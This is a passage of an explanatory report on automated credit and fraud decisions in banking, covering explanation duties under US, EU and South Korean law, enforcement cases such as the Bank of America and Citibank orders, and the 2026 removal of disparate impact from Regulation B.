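For loans, plain logistic regression is less accurate than XGBoost. Its average AUC was 0.783 on the four datasets that Ballegeer and colleagues used, compared with 0.837 for XGBoost. In the FinRegLab study, the figures were 0.820 and 0.871, although the logistic regression had far fewer features. Readable models that are more flexible than logistic regression should close some of this gap, and Baesens and colleagues cite several studies in which such models lost little accuracy.

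The FinRegLab results support the opposite view, that a bank can keep its complex model and explain it afterwards. In the lookalike test, the best SHAP tools did at least as well on complex models as on logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues also warn against treating their results on paths to approval as an argument for simple models, because a simple model may offer an applicant a neat path only because it leaves out most of what affects repayment. However, the study didn't test the benefits of readable models directly, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

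With a readable model, the bank still has to choose which customer to compare the applicant with. The two-feature model above fits in one line, but the main reason for the refusal still depended on whether the bank chose Ana or Ben. A bank has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of a post-hoc tool if a readable model matches the best black box on its own loans. If the readable model is clearly less accurate, though, the bank would be refusing more good payers to get reasons that careful use of SHAP could largely provide.

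### What American lenders must tell applicants

Two American laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to give reasons for refusals and for certain other unfavourable decisions, such as a cut in a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the first, requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and discourages listing more than four reasons. The lender doesn't have to describe the model, say whether a value was too high or too low, or tell the applicant how to get approved.

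A lender can meet these rules without an interpretable model, but it must work out which features lowered each refused applicant's score most relative to a defensible baseline, and describe those features in ordinary language. The reason for a refusal can also be a rule outside the model. If the bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is the reason, even if other features have large SHAP values.

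The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how this applies to complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. Blattner and colleagues note that it also told lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model, but didn't say how. The lookalike test is one way to do this. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders can't tick the closest item on the regulator's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason.

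Both circulars only interpret existing law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the Bureau keeps the circulars in force. In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov still described that duty as part of Regulation B.

### Automated refusals in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled who must provide this information in credit scoring and what it must contain.

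Case C-634/21, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* describes how SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts similar behaviour. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling doesn't restrict the type of model, but a company that sells scores may have to explain them itself, even if a bank employee signs off each decision but simply follows the score.

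The second, case C-203/22 of February 2025, began when a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such counterfactual explanations are therefore more useful in Europe than in America. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to submit them to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

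Under this ruling, sending the refused applicant above the equation for z would not be enough. The bank would do better to explain that it compares applicants' card balances and missed payments with those of past borrowers, and that it would have approved her if she had owed about €1,150.

Hamburg's data-protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated credit-card refusals properly, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's statement of 30 September. The company had automatically refused applications from several customers with good credit standing, and it didn't answer properly when they asked why. It replied with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the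 company accepted the penalty.

In a very similar earlier case in Berlin, Deutsche Kreditbank automatically refused a card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists a €300,000 penalty against the bank in May 2023.

Hamburg's statement describes the fine as a penalty for violating customers' rights in automated decisions, specifically by explaining the decisions poorly. The statement doesn't specify whether the company used machine learning. The same duty would have applied to a short list of fixed rules, though those would have been much easier to explain. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring.

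## Enforcement cases and the law in force

The fines in Hamburg and Berlin were for poor explanations of automated refusals. American authorities have also investigated the decisions themselves. Most of the American cases below ended in a consent order, a settlement in which a bank accepts penalties and new obligations without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. Simple rules and human decisions caused most of the documented harm, and an authority objected to a learned model in only one case.

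### Fraud filters and frozen accounts

In 2020, Bank of America ran prepaid debit cards for 12 US states, many of which used them to pay unemployment benefits. As the pandemic put millions of people out of work, reports of theft from the cards surged. US law requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. Until September 2020, the bank's investigators could compare the payment's location with the customer's home address, look at cash-machine footage or contact the customer.

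According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced these checks on 28 September 2020 with an automated filter that looked for three indicators. If a claim matched any of them, the bank rejected it and usually froze the account. A customer who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes the filter as "a simple set of flags", so it was probably a list of fixed rules, not a learned model.

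Customers with frozen accounts could not take money out or receive new benefits. In California, the bank generally made them prove their identity again to the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. Customers went weeks or months without their money, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, then took the money back.

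The CFPB counted about 188,000 rejected claims from customers whom the filter had wrongly judged. This count of false positives isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because the order doesn't include the number of false claims the filter stopped. The count may also include some people who weren't entitled to benefits, since the order lets the bank withhold compensation from anyone a state later finds ineligible.

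The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, and that the number of claims made this "unmanageable". The bank stopped freezing accounts in March 2021 and instead blocked cards until customers verified their identity. In June, it stopped relying on the filter alone.

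The CFPB's order required the bank to refund the disputed payments, pay customers a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze, and let them claim more through an independent administrator. It also bars the bank from rejecting a theft claim or freezing a benefit account solely because of an automated filter. The bank had to pay the CFPB a $100 million penalty, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which regulates national banks, added a penalty of $125 million.

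U.S. Bank also froze benefit cards in the summer of 2020 until customers verified their identity. In 2023, the CFPB ordered it to pay $20.7 million, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The bank said it introduced the freeze to prevent fraud after a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute.

The CFPB (2022) found that from at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money. The freezes affected more than a million customers.

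In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but the order gives no error rate and doesn't state whether the system used machine learning. The order puts more emphasis on the bank's response. Wells Fargo could have held only the suspicious deposit, and the order now requires it to use a lesser restraint of this kind whenever doing so is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank agreed to pay the affected customers more than $160 million, with at least $150 going to each. It also paid a $1.7 billion penalty, but that can't be used to estimate the cost of the freezes because it also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees.

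The earlier formula for blocking a payment helps explain why the response matters so much. For a €1,000 payment, the cut-off was 0.5% when a false alarm cost €5. It rises to 13% if a false alarm costs €150, and to 75% if it costs the customer €3,000 because she loses her home. A filter accurate enough to justify a text message may therefore be far too inaccurate to justify a freeze.

### Credit decisions by models and by people

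The Apple Card case began in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and decided who got it, used a statistical model that many people online suspected of discriminating against women.

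The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The Department's regression analysis of data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants showed that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. When the Department asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the Department, the bank could point to lawful factors in every case, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Spouses typically had different credit scores, though many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one.

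This is good evidence against a large gap between similar applicants. If half the applicants were women and the bank approved about half of all applicants, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates would be only about 0.3 percentage points. However, the Department didn't publish the size of any difference or the variables it adjusted for. It also didn't publish how it determined each applicant's sex, which card issuers generally can't ask about.

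The method also excludes any gap that comes from the credit records. If mortgages are more often in the husband's name, wives will have thinner files and lower limits, but this won't show up as unequal treatment in a comparison of people with equal files. The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scores can reflect and perpetuate past discrimination.

It did criticise the bank's customer service. American law required reasons for refusals but not for low limits, so some customers never learned why their limits differed. They also had to wait six months to appeal. After the complaints, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. In 2020, it introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants a list of steps towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

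The report also describes a small experiment with applicants whom the bank would otherwise have refused for lack of credit history. The bank tried using their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple, but ended the trial after concluding that these data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

At Citibank, by contrast, employees discriminated deliberately. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) covers only manually reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards from 2015 to 2021. Employees looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially with an address in or around Glendale, California, as signs of Armenian origin. They suspected these applicants of planning to run up large debts and disappear, and often refused them or demanded extra proof of income. Citibank disciplined employees who failed to spot and refuse such applications.

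Using regressions, the CFPB found that people with these surnames were refused significantly more often than similar applicants. Employees also made up reasons for the refusals. In 2016, one asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use". Supervisors and trainers told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

According to Banking Dive, Citi blamed a few employees who were trying to stop a known fraud ring, and agreed that basing credit decisions on national origin was unacceptable. Citi's explanation is hard to accept in full, given the instructions from supervisors and trainers. The CFPB ordered the bank to pay $1.4 million to customers and a $24.5 million penalty.

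If Citibank had trained a model to reproduce its employees' past decisions, the model could have continued this discrimination after the employees left. It could have learned to refuse applicants from Glendale even if its data contained no surnames. Training on repayment records would be safer, but they would lack outcomes for the applicants Citibank had refused.

Massachusetts made a similar complaint about an actual lender. In July 2025, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online student-loan company. The attorney general alleged problems with a learned model, a fixed rule and human decisions at the same company:

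- Earnest's model used the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
- A fixed rule automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least permanent residence in the United States.
- Earnest had trained models on its employees' discretionary decisions, and hadn't tested the models adequately for unequal effects.

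The college variable could give a borrower with a good record a worse score than an otherwise identical borrower from another college, because other students from their college had defaulted. The variable may still predict default, and no court decided whether Earnest had a good enough business reason to use it. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the college default rate and the residence rule, test its models for unfair results, and keep written policies on its use of AI.

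### How little cases reveal about frequency

These cases show that particular harms happened, but not how often banks cause them. The figures of 188,000 claims and more than a million customers come from banks that regulators chose to investigate. There are no matching figures for other banks, and the orders don't include how many of each bank's automated decisions were correct.

Regulators are also more likely to hear about some kinds of error than others. A customer whose benefits disappear knows that something is wrong and will probably complain. If a credit model wrongly refuses an extra two percentage points of the applicants in one group, 200 out of every 10,000 lose a loan, but none of them can tell that the refusal was a mistake. Only someone with data on all the applicants could find the gap. The lack of cases against learned models is therefore weak evidence that they are fair.

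The number of cases also depends on the regulator's priorities, and cases come well after the events they concern. The CFPB's order on Wells Fargo's freezes came six years after the bank stopped them.

Several of the orders have since ended. The CFPB (2025) ended Citibank's order in October 2025, about three years early, and waived any alleged failures to comply. The CFPB (2025) had done the same for U.S. Bank in September. Wells Fargo (2025) announced the end of its order in January 2025. This may have been routine, since the order could end 180 days after the bank reported that it had done everything required. None of these terminations withdrew the findings, and Citibank and U.S. Bank had already paid their penalties, so ending their orders early mainly removed the extra supervision that would have detected a relapse.

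The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026, as Hill (2026) reported in the Law360 article *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. The CFPB's order against the bank has a five-year term that runs to July 2027, and in June 2026 the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* page listed no early termination.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusals and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination. Until July 2026, it covered two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as Citibank did. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but has unequal effects without justification.

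The CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the second kind, effective 21 July. The rule also added a comment that the Act doesn't prohibit neutral criteria unless someone designed or applied them as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis.

The CFPB says on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page that the change makes the regulation consistent with the Act. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and when the CFPB proposed the rule in November 2025, it argued that these words cover a lender's reasons but not the effects of its decisions. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law contains a broader phrase, about making housing unavailable, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks.

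Opponents point out that committees in both houses of Congress endorsed the disparate-impact test when Congress expanded the Act in the 1970s, and that Regulation B had referred to it ever since. The CFPB replies that committee reports can't add to what a law says. The dispute is largely about how much weight a court should give to Congress's stated intentions when the text doesn't mention effects.

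Another objection is that a test of intent suits employees better than models. Gradient boosting can widen a gap between groups, or infer race from permitted variables, without anyone at the bank intending it. The new rule still covers a bank that deliberately chooses a variable as a stand-in for race. It is less clear whether it covers a bank that learns from its own tests that a variable works this way and keeps using it. A lender might decide it is safest not to test, and it now has less legal reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

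The cases give a rough idea of how much the rule changes:

| Case | Position under Regulation B since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citibank's treatment of Armenian Americans | Still unlawful, because it was intentional |
| Apple Card | A regulator could still look for intentional discrimination, but a gap in outcomes alone wouldn't breach the regulation |
| Earnest's use of college default rates | Lawful unless Earnest intended the variable as a proxy |
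| Frozen accounts at Bank of America and Wells Fargo | Unaffected, because those cases relied on other consumer-protection laws |

The rule made two other changes, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit now covers only words and images, so a bank's choice of where to open branches or advertise can't breach it by itself. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special-purpose credit programmes, which aim to reach people who would otherwise be refused. Supervision has also weakened. Cooley reports that the OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair-lending examinations.

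The National Urban League (a civil-rights organisation) and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the CFPB over all three changes on 29 October 2026. In the press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, argues that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in financial products that use AI, and that the CFPB is abandoning a tool that has reduced it.

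One of the release's main examples is that mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. This supports the claim that gaps persist, but the rule matters less for mortgages than for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages. The lawsuit in the federal district court for Massachusetts doesn't suspend the rule unless the court orders a suspension.

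### State laws that still apply

Cooley warns lenders that state fair-lending laws may still impose liability for disparate impact. Massachusetts, for example, used its consumer-protection and fair-lending laws against Earnest. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil-rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover lending. New York's Department of Financial Services checks the banks it supervises for disparate impact in lending, as it did for the Apple Card.

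Large national banks must follow these laws even though their main regulator is federal. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce the state's fair-lending law, although a state can't examine the bank's books as a supervisor would. That limit makes it harder for states to enforce the law when the evidence consists of a model and its data.

A nationwide lender could use one model in states whose laws recognise disparate impact and another elsewhere, but it would have to build, validate and monitor both. Many lenders will probably find it easier to use a single model and keep testing it for disparate impact. A lender that operates only in states without such laws has much less reason to keep testing.

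### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU has moved in the opposite direction on credit scoring, though slowly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes any AI system intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A bank that builds its own credit model will have to:

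- work out how the model could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and keep reviewing them while the model is in use;
- check that the training data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation, test the model's accuracy, and have the system record its operation automatically;
- design the system so that a trained employee can understand its output, overrule it and switch it off;
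- assess for itself whether the model meets the requirements, register it in an EU database, and report serious incidents.

A bank that uses a credit model, whether its own or a supplier's, will have to:

- follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it;
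- tell applicants that it uses the system, and explain the system's part in a decision if a refused applicant asks.

Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Banks can meet some of the duties through the internal controls that banking law already requires.

A small lender can't avoid the duties in the first list simply by using a ready-made network. TabPFN-3 becomes a credit-scoring system only when someone applies it to loans, so a bank that does this would probably take on the developer's duties itself. It would then have to document a model that someone else pretrained on millions of artificial tables. With 20 defaults, it would also have difficulty showing that its own context data are representative.

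The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify whether fairness means equal approval rates, equal error rates or calibration. A bank has to look for bias and deal with it, but it has to decide for itself what to measure. Models in use before the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Banks retrain credit models regularly, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change.

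To look for bias by ethnicity, religion or health, a bank needs data that EU privacy law normally forbids it to process. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems if they couldn't detect and correct bias with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. The amended text extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to AI systems outside the high-risk category. A bank that buys its credit scores could therefore test them for bias itself. It has to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

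This removes a legal obstacle but doesn't provide the data. Most European banks don't know their customers' ethnicity, customers may not want to tell them, and estimates from names and addresses contain errors. Age and sex are easier to study because banks usually have both and privacy law doesn't class them as specially protected.

### The exemption for fraud detection

The AI Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. There are reasonable arguments for this. Banks have to change fraud detectors quickly when thieves change tactics, and a public record of how a detector works could help the thieves. Most false alarms also cause little harm, because the customer only has to confirm a payment.

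The frozen-account cases undermine the last argument. Losing all access to benefits for two months can do more damage than being refused a credit card, but only a model used to refuse the card, not one used to freeze the account, will be classed as high-risk.

Still, removing the exemption might not have helped Bank of America's customers. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a filter with three fixed flags would probably fall outside the Act. Requiring human oversight would not have been enough by itself either, since Wells Fargo's employees reviewed the flagged accounts and the bank still froze too much money.

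Other European laws apply more directly because they regulate how a bank treats its customers, whatever technology it uses. Under the EU's payment services directive, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud, but it must then report those grounds to a national authority in writing. A bank that blocks a card normally has to tell the customer why, and unblock or replace the card once the reason no longer applies. The General Data Protection Regulation's limits on fully automated decisions also cover fraud detection if the decision significantly affects someone, as freezing an account that holds their benefit payments surely would.

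These rules resemble the American remedies. The CFPB restricted what Bank of America and Wells Fargo could do based on a fraud alert, without specifying how accurate their fraud filters had to be. That approach is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether an account was frozen without evaluating a model. But it does little to reveal whether a detector wrongly blocks one group's payments more often than another's. The amended AI Act lets a European bank use sensitive data to investigate this, but the exemption means the Act's high-risk rules don't require the bank to do so.

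The line between fraud detection and credit scoring can also be unclear. Citibank employees refused credit to people they suspected of planning not to repay, which is both a suspicion of fraud and a prediction of default. A European bank that used a model for the same purpose might call it a fraud detector to avoid the high-risk duties. The exemption depends on what the system is for, so supervisors will have to look at how the bank uses the score, not just what it calls the model.

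### South Korea

Since 2020, South Korea's Credit Information Act has given people the right to ask a lender or credit bureau whether it assessed them automatically, what the result was, and which main criteria and data it used. They can also submit information in their favour and ask for a new assessment. This second right could help someone with little credit history more than an explanation alone would, because they can add evidence missing from their file.

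South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Companies must manage risks, provide for human supervision, and explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically feasible. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it wouldn't impose fines for at least the first year. For a large bank, the right to a new assessment under the older law may therefore have more practical effect than these fines.
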